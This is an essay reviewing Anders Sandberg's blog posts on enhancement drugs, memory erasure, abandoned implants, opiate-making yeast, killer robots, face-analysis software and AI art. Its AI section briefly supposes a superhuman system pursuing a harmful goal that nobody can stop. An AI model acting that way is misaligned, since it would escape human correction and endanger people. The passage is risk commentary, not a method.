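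In *Just do(pe) it?* (January 2025), the philosophers Heidi Matisonn and Jacek Brzozowski apply the worry about competition to academic staff. They describe an "academic arms race" in which universities judge people by how many papers they publish and grants they win. Enhancers would help individuals keep up, but universities would respond by expecting more, and academics with caring responsibilities or few resources would fall further behind. Like Sandberg, they want universities to change how they measure success, but they are less hopeful about what enhancers would do in the meantime. Sandberg thought better cognition had absolute benefits as well as competitive ones, but the absolute benefits are doubtful if the extra papers mainly serve to raise a publication count.

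Many of Sandberg's arguments also appear in his 2009 paper with Bostrom, which the journal first received in August 2006. There, Bostrom and Sandberg argued that better cognition is more than a competitive good, that whether enhancers are cheating depends on what school is for, and that regulation built around disease obstructs enhancement. The posts therefore come from the same period of work as the paper and do not simply popularise a finished article. They mostly add cases, such as the student who keeps holy days, and the practical suggestions about grading.

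### Beetroot juice at the Tour de France

In 2011 researchers gave competitive club cyclists half a litre of beetroot juice, which is rich in nitrate, or the same juice with the nitrate removed. Nitrate reduces the oxygen some kinds of exercise require, and the cyclists who drank it finished a 16.1 km course 2.7% faster. Sandberg asked in *Ban the beets?* whether to ban the juice in sport.

Sandberg went through the three usual objections to doping. The juice seemed safe, although the dose contained 4 to 12 times the nitrate in a typical American's daily diet. It was fair because anyone could buy it, and a rider who disliked the taste had no better complaint than one who disliked spandex. A healthy vegetable drink also fit the spirit of sport, almost to the point of parody. Knowing how nitrate affects the body did not make drinking the juice objectionable, since by that standard runners who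 understand carbohydrates could not eat spaghetti before a marathon.

The example suggests that the case against doping depends little on whether a substance is a drug, since a pill with the same effect, price and safety as beetroot juice would pass the same tests. It also shows how sport differs from study, a distinction Sandberg had used in 2008 to compare exam drugs with doping. If every rider drinks the juice, they all go faster and their places need not change, whereas students can all gain knowledge together. The lack of overall gain in sport is no reason to ban beetroot juice, because it would do almost no harm even if every rider drank it. If every rider took a dangerous drug, however, they would all take the risk and none would gain a place.

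### Cleverer people who mean harm

In 2008 Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson challenged the assumption behind these arguments that better thinking is good for the world. They argued that it might be disastrous, because it would speed up science, including the science of nuclear and biological weapons, and put the results within reach of more people. Among billions of people, a few will want to use such weapons. The danger resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the person who acts has bad motives instead of a mistaken estimate. As Matisonn and Brzozowski summarise the proposal, research on cognitive enhancement should stop unless moral enhancement, the improvement of people's motives and character, advances with it.

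John Harris, another philosopher, replied that waiting could cause mass suffering, because cleverer people might also cure diseases sooner. Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that research that could help wicked people do harm may also be the only way to discover how to improve anyone's morals. In 2023 Gordon and Ragonese suggested starting moral enhancement with the researchers who work on it.

Sandberg's posts on study drugs do not address the objection. It has little force against a pill that improves some test scores by 10–20%, because universities and the internet already do far more to make malicious people more capable. It is much stronger against the powerful enhancers that Bostrom wanted medicine to develop. Savulescu's own position is awkward, since in his response on the blog that same year he called for research on modafinil and doubted that a ban was the right answer.

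### From erased memories to abandoned eyes

Two posts deal with erasing bad memories. The first, *Should We Be Erasing Memories?* (2008), followed experiments in which mice lost painful memories after scientists made them overproduce a certain protein. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu concluded that people should be free to use such methods unless they harm others. They worried more about subtle harm to the user. A soldier who forgot what he did in a war might misjudge his own courage or cruelty in the next crisis. A drunk driver's victim who was treated to dull the memory might forgive too easily, without the resentment that real forgiveness has to overcome.

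They also thought some people might have a duty to remember. A Holocaust survivor's memories and Neil Armstrong's memories of the moon are evidence for the whole world. Such a duty might rule out altering a memory unless it was very traumatic. This exception removes much of the survivor's duty because the memories that are most valuable as evidence are also the most painful.

In 2009 a small study tested propranolol on volunteers who had learned to fear an image paired with an electric shock. Those who took the drug before seeing the image again startled less the next day than those who took a placebo. Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist, told the *Daily Mail* that removing bad memories would change who people are. Sandberg replied in *Am I allowed to throw away my memories* that people constantly rebuild their memories and easily acquire false ones, so voluntary editing would only add to an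 existing process. He thought it absurd to leave a rape victim suffering so that she could fully hate her attacker.

Accidental changes to memory weaken the claim that it is a faithful record, but they do not show that deliberate changes are harmless. Sandberg's condition about force is also hard to reconcile with his own example of a serial killer whose identity doctors might alter as an alternative to execution or prison. Someone who accepts treatment to avoid execution is hardly choosing freely.

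In the 2008 post, Sandberg mainly discusses what people with altered memories owe to themselves and others, and in the 2009 post he adds that society should keep its shared records truthful. Neither post covers what a doctor or manufacturer owes the patient afterwards. Around the end of 2010, Sandberg was still asking what should be permitted when he wrote about Lepht Anonym, who implanted home-made electronics in her own body in her kitchen. He asked whether this was self-harm that should be prevented or self-expression that should be protected.

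By 2022, Second Sight had stopped supporting its Argus II retinal implant. Boing Boing reported in *Bionic eye company going out of business* (2022) that more than 350 people had the company's implants. A single broken wire could leave them blind again. In *Your eyes will be discontinued* (2022), Sandberg argued that the failure of such an implant was worse than that of an ordinary gadget. Users spend time and effort learning to see with an implant, and their brains learn to interpret its signals, so it becomes part of them, much like a natural organ. In an earlier trial of artificial vision, some patients had paid up to $200,000 to take part and felt a profound loss when the devices failed or the trial ended.

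The bioethicist Joseph Fins had proposed a principle of non-abandonment, under which researchers and sponsors must provide continuing care and pay for it. Sandberg thought this did not help once a company had gone out of business, since nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. He proposed a legal right to repair, with manufacturers releasing technical and software information, and more use of open designs. He also wanted patients to give informed consent to the economics of a device as well as its medical effects. He admitted that repairs might still cost more than patients could afford.

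Insolvency excuses a company only once its money is gone, and it can set funds aside before then. In *When Your Patient Outlives the Start-Up That Created Their Medical Device*, Dick suggested in 2023 that lawmakers might require companies to pay into a patient fund in their early years. According to BioEdge, Second Sight raised $57.5 million in June 2021, after it had discontinued the implant, so for a time its priorities may have mattered as much as its lack of money. Sandberg had considered requirements for aftercare, but feared they would burden the market with liabilities and slow development. He also thought they would do more to pay for removing implants than for keeping them working. A patient fund would share the first drawback, though a patient who could go blind again might well accept slower development.

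Sandberg's concern therefore moved from permission towards responsibility, though the change rests on very few posts and partly reflects the technologies he discussed. A dose of modafinil wears off in hours and, unlike an implant, needs no replacement parts. His underlying value, personal control, stayed much the same. In 2008 he wanted radio tags that their wearers could switch off, and in 2022 he wrote that people who cannot control their body parts do not control themselves.

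### Yeast that makes opiates

By May 2015, several research groups had together worked out every step needed for yeast to turn sugar into morphine. Sandberg wrote in *Strange brew* that he thought he had "called the news almost exactly five years ago". He probably meant *Today we lost the drug war* (2010), which discussed the writer Quinn Norton's argument that synthetic biology would end the drug war. Norton expected addicts, some of them scientists, to engineer and share organisms that make drugs. Sandberg agreed that motivated people would use any easy and untraceable method, and noted that once somebody had made a drug-producing yeast, anyone could pass on samples.

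This prediction was fair but vague. Sandberg took the main idea from Norton, did not mention opiates, gave no date and acknowledged that synthetic biology might never be good for making drugs. Scientists had also made substantial progress by then. *Advances in the biosynthesis of naturally occurring benzylisoquinoline alkaloids* (2025) recounts that Kristy Hawkins and Christina Smolke had engineered yeast to convert a chemical they supplied into reticuline and salutaridine, two compounds that poppies make in the process of producing morphine.

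The 2015 results were also far from making home brewing practical. According to Discover Magazine, the method announced in May needed three strains of yeast in sequence, and 300 litres of yeast for one 30-milligram dose of morphine. The University of Alberta (2015) said researchers could combine all the steps in one strain in as little as 18 months. In August, Smolke's group at Stanford reported yeast that made opioids from sugar, but Gizmodo reported that a single Vicodin tablet's worth of hydrocodone would take 4,400 gallons. When Smolke tested the strain under home-brewing conditions, it produced no opiates, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

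That May, a comment in *Nature* had called for regulation of opiate-making yeast. It proposed engineering strains of little use to criminals, having DNA suppliers screen orders for opiate-making genes, confining the yeast to licensed laboratories and extending drug laws to cover it. Sandberg thought some of this worth doing but expected it only to delay the spread, because criminals could build their own strains from published papers and nobody could recall a self-copying organism once it had escaped. A reader objected that governments already keep many easily made drugs rare. Sandberg answered that those drugs need ingredients the authorities can monitor, while yeast might need only sugar, and that work which takes experts years would one day take amateurs months.

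Sandberg therefore wanted to speed up protective technologies, such as tests for contaminated brews, better treatment for overdoses and addiction, and safer ways of taking drugs. He had recommended a similar approach for study drugs. But he thought opiates so harmful that it might be right to limit access to them, and admitted that this was hard to reconcile with his libertarian leanings. His 2010 post had given no date for home brewing, but in *Brewing bad policy* (2015), on his personal blog, he predicted that people would be able to brew many strong drugs discreetly at home within 10 to 20 years.

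Progress since then has favoured industry. In 2016, *Total biosynthesis of opiates by stepwise fermentation using engineered Escherichia coli* reported that bacteria had produced 2.1 milligrams per litre of thebaine, a raw material for several opioid medicines. This was about 300 times the yield of the 2015 yeast, but the process took four separate cultures, which would not suit an amateur. Smolke's group set up a company, Antheia, to commercialise its method, according to BioCentury's *Poppy-free opiates*. Antheia announced in early 2024 that it had made thebaine at commercial scale. So far the yeast has been used in factories rather than homes, though Sandberg's forecast for home brewing runs until 2035.

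## Artificial intelligence, robots and algorithms

Only one of Sandberg's posts, *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, discusses at length the fear that machines might threaten humanity. He wrote it after the University of Cambridge announced in November 2012 a centre to study threats to human survival, led by Huw Price and Martin Rees with Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Dangerous machines were only one of the centre's subjects, but the press focused on them. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the centre planned "(believe it or not)" to study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". A forum post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge* (2012), collected two days of coverage and noted that Google News listed 119 sources. One was a story of 26 November about Cambridge "boffins",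 whose headline Sandberg quoted, so his post dates from the last five weeks of 2012.

### Asteroids, demons and terminators

Sandberg began by asking when it is worth paying people to study a risk. If experts gave very different estimates of the chance that a large asteroid would hit the Earth within a century, he thought most people would happily fund astronomers to find out. If the risk turned out to be low, everyone could turn to more urgent problems, and if it was high, they could start to prepare. He thought most people would regard nuclear war and climate change as so large and well understood that researchers should go straight to looking for solutions. But hardly anyone would fund a study of the danger from summoning demons, because it already seems so unlikely.

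Sandberg thought dangerous AI had more in common with an asteroid than with demons, although many people put it in the same category as demons. His reason was that experts disagreed about it, though he also saw reasons to doubt their expertise. He thought research on it might also be good value, because people can reduce a danger they have not yet created much more easily than an existing one, and a little work on a neglected question often teaches a great deal.

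He blamed the mockery on what he called the silliness heuristic, the habit of dismissing a claim because it sounds silly. He distinguished four kinds of silliness, and the idea of dangerous machines can illustrate them all. It is epistemically silly if it seems absurd or obviously false, as it might to someone who thinks computers only follow instructions. It is practically silly if believing it would change nothing, as for a commuter who would go to work either way. It is socially silly to a professor who fears that colleagues will associate her with science-fiction fans. It is politically silly if it has few supporters, violates sacred values or seems impossible to act on, as limits on a profitable industry might seem to a minister.

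Only the first kind concerns whether the claim is true, and even then people mostly go by resemblance and rarely weigh the evidence. Sandberg compared the reaction to the "yuck" response in ethics, where people reject some practices as immoral with little thought. He accepted that the reaction filters out a lot of nonsense. But past experience shapes these intuitions, so they are a poor guide to technology unlike anything people have known. This is a reason to investigate AI, though it does not show that AI is dangerous. Sandberg acknowledged arguments that AI is impossible or harmless, but said there were counterarguments.

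The press made the problem worse. Journalists like a strong contrast, and staid Cambridge studying killer robots provided one. They illustrate stories with images everyone knows, so they use the Terminator even when the researchers explain that the real threat is quite different. Outlets then copy one another, and journalists form their idea of the subject from that coverage.

Researchers could try to avoid this in four ways, but each had a cost:

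- They could use a dull title such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but the public and funders would ignore it too.
- They could speak only to important people, who are often even more sensitive to social and political embarrassment.
- They could play down everything radical, but they would lose the most valuable part of the work and might end up trying to silence colleagues who mentioned it.
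- They could lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next. Sandberg thought this was probably best, but it does not fit into a soundbite and might take a lifetime.

### How small a risk can people ignore?

Sandberg concluded that people should put more effort into checking a claim the more likely it seems at the start, the more important it would be if true, and the more later effort the check could save.

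This rule seems to admit any wild idea if its inventor makes the stakes high enough. Suppose someone puts the chance of a demon ending the world at one in a trillion, but counts a million billion future lives. The expected loss is a thousand lives, which would justify a lot of research on demons. The third part of the rule gives some protection, because nobody knows what research would settle the question or what anyone should do differently afterwards. One can also just as easily imagine a demon that attacks only people who study demons. AI does better on the third part, since researchers can test how machines behave and change how they build them. But Sandberg did not spell this out, and his rule sets no minimum probability.

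A reader who had worked on large infrastructure projects commented that risk analysts quickly ignored "silly" risks. Sandberg replied that when such risks do happen, people rename them black swans and never admit to having laughed. He suggested that people might ignore any risk smaller than one in 7 billion a year, because with about 7 billion people alive, even a disaster that killed everyone would cause less than one expected death a year at that probability. But he immediately doubted this cut-off, because Bostrom's arguments about future generations and Shackel's about the collider suggested that even much smaller risks might matter.

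It is also hard to show that a risk is that small, since any argument for safety may be flawed. Sandberg thought it would take at least three or four independent arguments, each 99.9% certain. The chance that three such arguments would all fail is one in a billion, which is seven times too high, so three would be enough only if the chance of disaster when all three failed was below one in seven. The chance that four would all fail is one in a trillion, which is low enough.

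Sandberg noted that the work grows only with the logarithm of the probability, so each extra argument of this quality makes the remaining doubt a thousand times smaller. If there were a thousand future people for every living one, the cut-off would fall to one in 7 trillion, but five arguments would be enough. The difficulty is finding independent arguments, because if all five rely on the same theory, they may fail together.

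### Present harms and loss of control

At least seven posts are mainly about AI, robots or algorithms, and six of these deal with present or imminent harms. Only the one on terminators is about losing control of far more capable machines, and it is mostly about whether anyone should study the subject. A few other posts touch on computing, including ones on electronic voting machines, the sale of computer-generated theorems, and big data and civil rights, but none is about loss of control.

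Sandberg distinguished these two dangers most clearly in a comment under a 2013 post on military robots. He thought questions about the ethics of "subhuman" machines themselves were largely a distraction from the real problem, which was that autonomy let people avoid responsibility. He wrote that giving superhuman machines the right motivations was "a life-and-death matter for our species". If an army uses a drone carelessly and it kills the wrong people, the remedy is to hold the army to account. That remedy would not work against a system that pursued a harmful goal and was too capable for anyone to stop.

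He thought the second danger at least as important. In *Artificial intelligence* (2015), an article for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the most serious risks came from very smart systems that might emerge later. Such systems would make goals easier to achieve, whether or not those goals were sane or moral. He had just signed an open letter calling for AI research to aim at social benefit as well as capability. In his experience, people working on AI and people working on its safety wanted roughly the same thing. He saw a bigger gap between those who studied remote theoretical problems and those who studied present ones. The article appeared just over two years after the Terminator headlines, which suggests that specialists already found the subject much less silly. The shortage of such posts on the blog probably reflects its format, since news stories about drones and apps were much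 more common than news about superintelligence.

### Who answers for a killer robot?

In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, warned that armies would soon have robots with a good deal of freedom to kill. The usual safeguard was that a trained person made the final decision. In *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, Sandberg asked whether that safeguard would last.

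Sandberg distinguished formally approving an attack from actually considering it. An operator with many machines, too much information and a few seconds to decide will come to trust the machines' judgment and approve whatever they propose. Rules could guarantee the operator time to think, but this would slow the army down, and commanders would press for quick approval. Operators might then be charged with insubordination if they took their time, and would break the rules if they hurried. He concluded that robots would in effect make some lethal decisions whatever the official policy was, and that their "real victims" might include soldiers who had to answer for actions that were not their own.

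Sharkey's main worry was that robots cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Sandberg gave the example of a white flag, which might be a muddy T-shirt or a handkerchief. If programmers made the robots cautious, enemy soldiers would learn to dress so that the robots did not shoot them, but less cautious robots would kill people who were surrendering. He compared a commander of robots to someone in charge of animals, who does not fully control them but is responsible for releasing them and for what they can foreseeably do. An industry spokesman had dismissed Sharkey's warnings as "scare stories". Sandberg thought they were a necessary start to the debate, and believed that lawyers and governments could work out proper rules of command.

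He returned to the subject in *Cry havoc and let slip the robots of war?* (2013), after the UN investigator Christof Heyns called for a moratorium. Heyns argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life. In response, Sandberg gave the example of a landmine designed to spare civilians. It might still be wrong to use, but it would be less arbitrary than an ordinary mine, so more autonomy can sometimes make a weapon less bad.

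Sandberg argued that a weapon carries out people's choices, but an unpredictable one does so unreliably, and nobody can then say who made the mistake. The blame may be spread across an army and several companies, and the software will probably be secret. He therefore set two conditions for using such weapons. Investigators must be able to inspect and test how the weapons behave, and everyone in the war zone, including civilians, must know enough about them to stay safe. If civilians cannot avoid setting off an attack, the weapon is indiscriminate.

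The second condition would be very hard to meet. An army that told civilians exactly what its robots treat as a threat would also tell the enemy, whose fighters could use the information as Sandberg had predicted in 2009. Taken seriously, his conditions might therefore rule out most of these weapons near civilians, though he did not propose a ban in the post. He told a commenter that a moratorium would be nice but was unlikely, and that nobody could say when people had thought about the ethics for long enough. He preferred to have international lawyers draft preliminary rules before the first cases reached The Hague.

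### When to ban a kind of robot

By 2015 Sandberg had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, in favour of banning autonomous weapons. That year a new campaign sought to ban sex robots, on the grounds that they would turn women and children into objects and reduce human empathy. In *Sex and death among the robots*, he explained why he would not sign a similar letter against sex robots.

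Sandberg argued that a killer robot harms its victim directly, whereas a sex robot has no obvious victim. Campaigners against sex robots feared their effect on how people treat each other, but many other things also affect this, such as books, dating apps and laws. A ban might therefore fail while better remedies went unused. He proposed asking of any such campaign whether a ban would make the bad act less common, and whether something else would work better. He expected most future campaigns to fail this test. Driverless cars would sometimes kill people, for instance, but he thought they would save many more lives once they dominated the roads.

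The test is useful, but it does not separate the two cases as neatly as Sandberg suggested. A ban on killer robots would certainly reduce killing by robots, just as a ban on sex robots would reduce sex with robots. But the total number of deaths is what matters, and it might not fall if armies sent soldiers or remotely piloted drones instead. When a commenter asked why a killer robot was worse than a drone, Sandberg gave better reasons. Robots blur responsibility, cannot refuse an immoral order, and can be mass-produced, which may tempt countries into an arms race. These are strong reasons for a ban, but they also concern indirect effects on institutions. Sandberg had become more hopeful about bans since 2013. He pointed out that bans on landmines and biological weapons had had some success, and that a ban could be useful without being total.

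Another commenter complained that he had ignored the feminist critique of male sexuality behind the campaign, which is about power and objectification. Sandberg replied that this critique often took too narrow a view of what people want, but he agreed that the campaign was really closer to one against pornography. Its founder, Kathleen Richardson, later quoted his remarks about the two letters in the abstract of a talk, *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*

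Danaher, Earp and Sandberg (2017) took the question further in an academic chapter, *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, which again used lessons from the campaign against killer robots. They argued that a general campaign against sex robots would be hard to support without very conservative views about sex, which many of the campaigners would reject. However, they accepted that some concerns about how people develop the robots were legitimate.

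### A code for algorithms

Also in 2015, Sandberg helped write the Biosphere Code, a manifesto on the ethical use of algorithms that came largely from the Stockholm Resilience Centre. In *Don't write evil algorithms*, he asked whether people could make and use algorithms more ethically, and whether such a code would help. He defined an algorithm broadly, as a set of precise steps towards a goal, which includes even the procedure for becoming a British citizen. Software deserves special attention because people can copy it endlessly. If thousands of banks use the same risk model, they may all make the same mistake while believing they decided independently.

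The code's seven principles are to consider the effects of one's algorithms, serve humanity and the biosphere, share benefits and risks fairly, keep algorithms flexible, prepare for surprises, collect data openly and leave room for play and beauty. In his commentary, Sandberg distinguished an algorithm that works correctly from one that does good, since a program can do exactly what its author intended and still cause harm because people use it for the wrong purpose. He concluded that people could not predict such effects well enough from theory, so societies should measure them and give people incentives to avoid known harms.

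A critic in the comments thought the code was liberal politics presented as neutral advice. The critic proposed stronger rules that would let anyone affected by an algorithm veto it or appeal against its result, and would require financial algorithms to redistribute wealth. Sandberg said he was probably the most right-wing person at the meeting that produced the code, and asked what would happen if somebody vetoed long division or alphabetical order. The critic replied that alphabetical order is known to disadvantage some people.

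The veto would be unworkable, as the critic half admitted by predicting that it might bankrupt Google and cause a global economic collapse. But the critic was right that businesses could sign most of the code and carry on as before, because a duty to "consider" effects is almost impossible to break. An appeal, by contrast, lets a person challenge a specific decision, and Sandberg agreed that all functions of society need proper appeals.

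### Software that judges faces

The start-up Faception claimed that its software could pick out terrorists, paedophiles, good poker players and very intelligent people by their faces, and said it had already sold the technology to a homeland security agency. In *Hide your face?* (2016), Sandberg asked what would be wrong with such software even if it worked. He distinguished face interpretation, which tries to infer character, from face recognition, which identifies a person. He thought face interpretation was probably just physiognomy, the old belief that features reveal character, while face recognition was improving fast.

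His main objection to face interpretation was that terrorists are very rare. He assumed 100 terrorists behind each of the 13,463 attacks in 2014, which comes to about 2 in every 10,000 people worldwide. If the software caught every terrorist and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag 2 terrorists and about 100 innocent people in every 10,000, or 50 innocent people for each terrorist.

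With less generous assumptions, the result is far worse. At a hypothetical airport with a million passengers, ten of them terrorists, software that catches 90% of terrorists and wrongly flags 5% of other people would flag 9 terrorists and about 50,000 innocent passengers. A flagged passenger would have roughly a 1 in 5,600 chance of being a terrorist. Even 5% may be optimistic, since Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that Faception itself estimated a 20% error rate for certain traits.

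Sandberg feared that confirmation bias would make false alarms worse, even those that led only to an extra check. In an earlier post, he had described how the FBI detained an innocent man for two weeks because his fingerprint partly matched one from the Madrid bombings. Investigators took his lack of a passport as a sign that he had been travelling in secret.

The software might also learn the wrong pattern. One program seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but was detecting snow, because all the wolf photographs were taken in winter. Software meant to detect terrorists might likewise detect ethnicity instead. Independent tests could reveal this, but Sandberg expected that the company would never allow them, since governments would buy the product anyway.

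Face recognition posed a different problem because it worked. A Russian app, FindFace, could identify 70% of people in crowd photographs from their pictures on a social network, and online vigilantes had already used it to find the profiles of women who acted in pornography. Sandberg had long wanted people to be able to keep their different identities apart, but he now thought that everyone would probably become identifiable at a distance. He therefore focused on how people may act on the information, whether they can do so in secret and who answers for the errors. This approach suits recognition better than interpretation, because rules on use can limit the harm from a correct identification, but software that merely guesses that someone is a terrorist should usually not be used at all.

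### Art without artists

In *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake* (2022), Sandberg discussed a dispute that had arisen within weeks over new programs such as Stable Diffusion, which could turn a written description into a picture in seconds. An image made this way had won an art prize at a state fair. Artists complained that companies had trained the programs on their work without paying them and were now using the programs to compete with them. Sandberg asked whether magazines had a duty to use human illustrators, and whether artists had a claim on the programs or their output.

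He saw no clear duty to commission human work. Many artists regard illustration as a chore and might prefer a direct payment, though others enjoy it or learn from it. Societies support some crafts for their cultural value, but then have to decide who counts as an artist. He also expected little from voluntary choices, because most magazines have tiny margins.

On ownership, he distinguished copying a picture from imitating a style. The trained program was a file of about four gigabytes, too small to store its training pictures, so he argued that it made new images. The law generally does not protect a style, and human artists also learn by imitation. When a commenter called the programs machines for laundering intellectual property, Sandberg replied that the same could then be said of any artist who had seen Mickey Mouse.

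The file size shows only that the program cannot hold every picture. It could still hold a few, especially ones that appear many times online. The comparison with human artists also leaves out scale. As Sandberg himself noted, there were already far more pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski than Rutkowski had made, and no human imitator could have produced so many so quickly.

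Cartoonists, painters and designers each have their own rules about tracing and borrowing, which they worked out slowly in fairly small groups. The new programs affected all of them at once, before anyone could agree on how to use them. The "reflective equilibrium" in Sandberg's title is a balance between general principles and judgments about particular cases, and he feared that technology would now change too fast for people to reach one. He also recalled a 2013 study that gave artists only a 4.2% chance of being automated, and expected similar surprises in other jobs.

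In an essay on AI art more than two years later, the Prindle Institute (2025) suggested that the artists' complaint was sometimes about trademarks but perhaps more often about free riding, because developers use artists' images without payment in a way that threatens their livelihoods. It also warned against letting sympathy for working artists decide whether AI images can be good art. The free-riding complaint is harder for Sandberg to answer than the charge of plagiarism, because even if every image a program makes is new, its developers have still profited from work they did not pay for.
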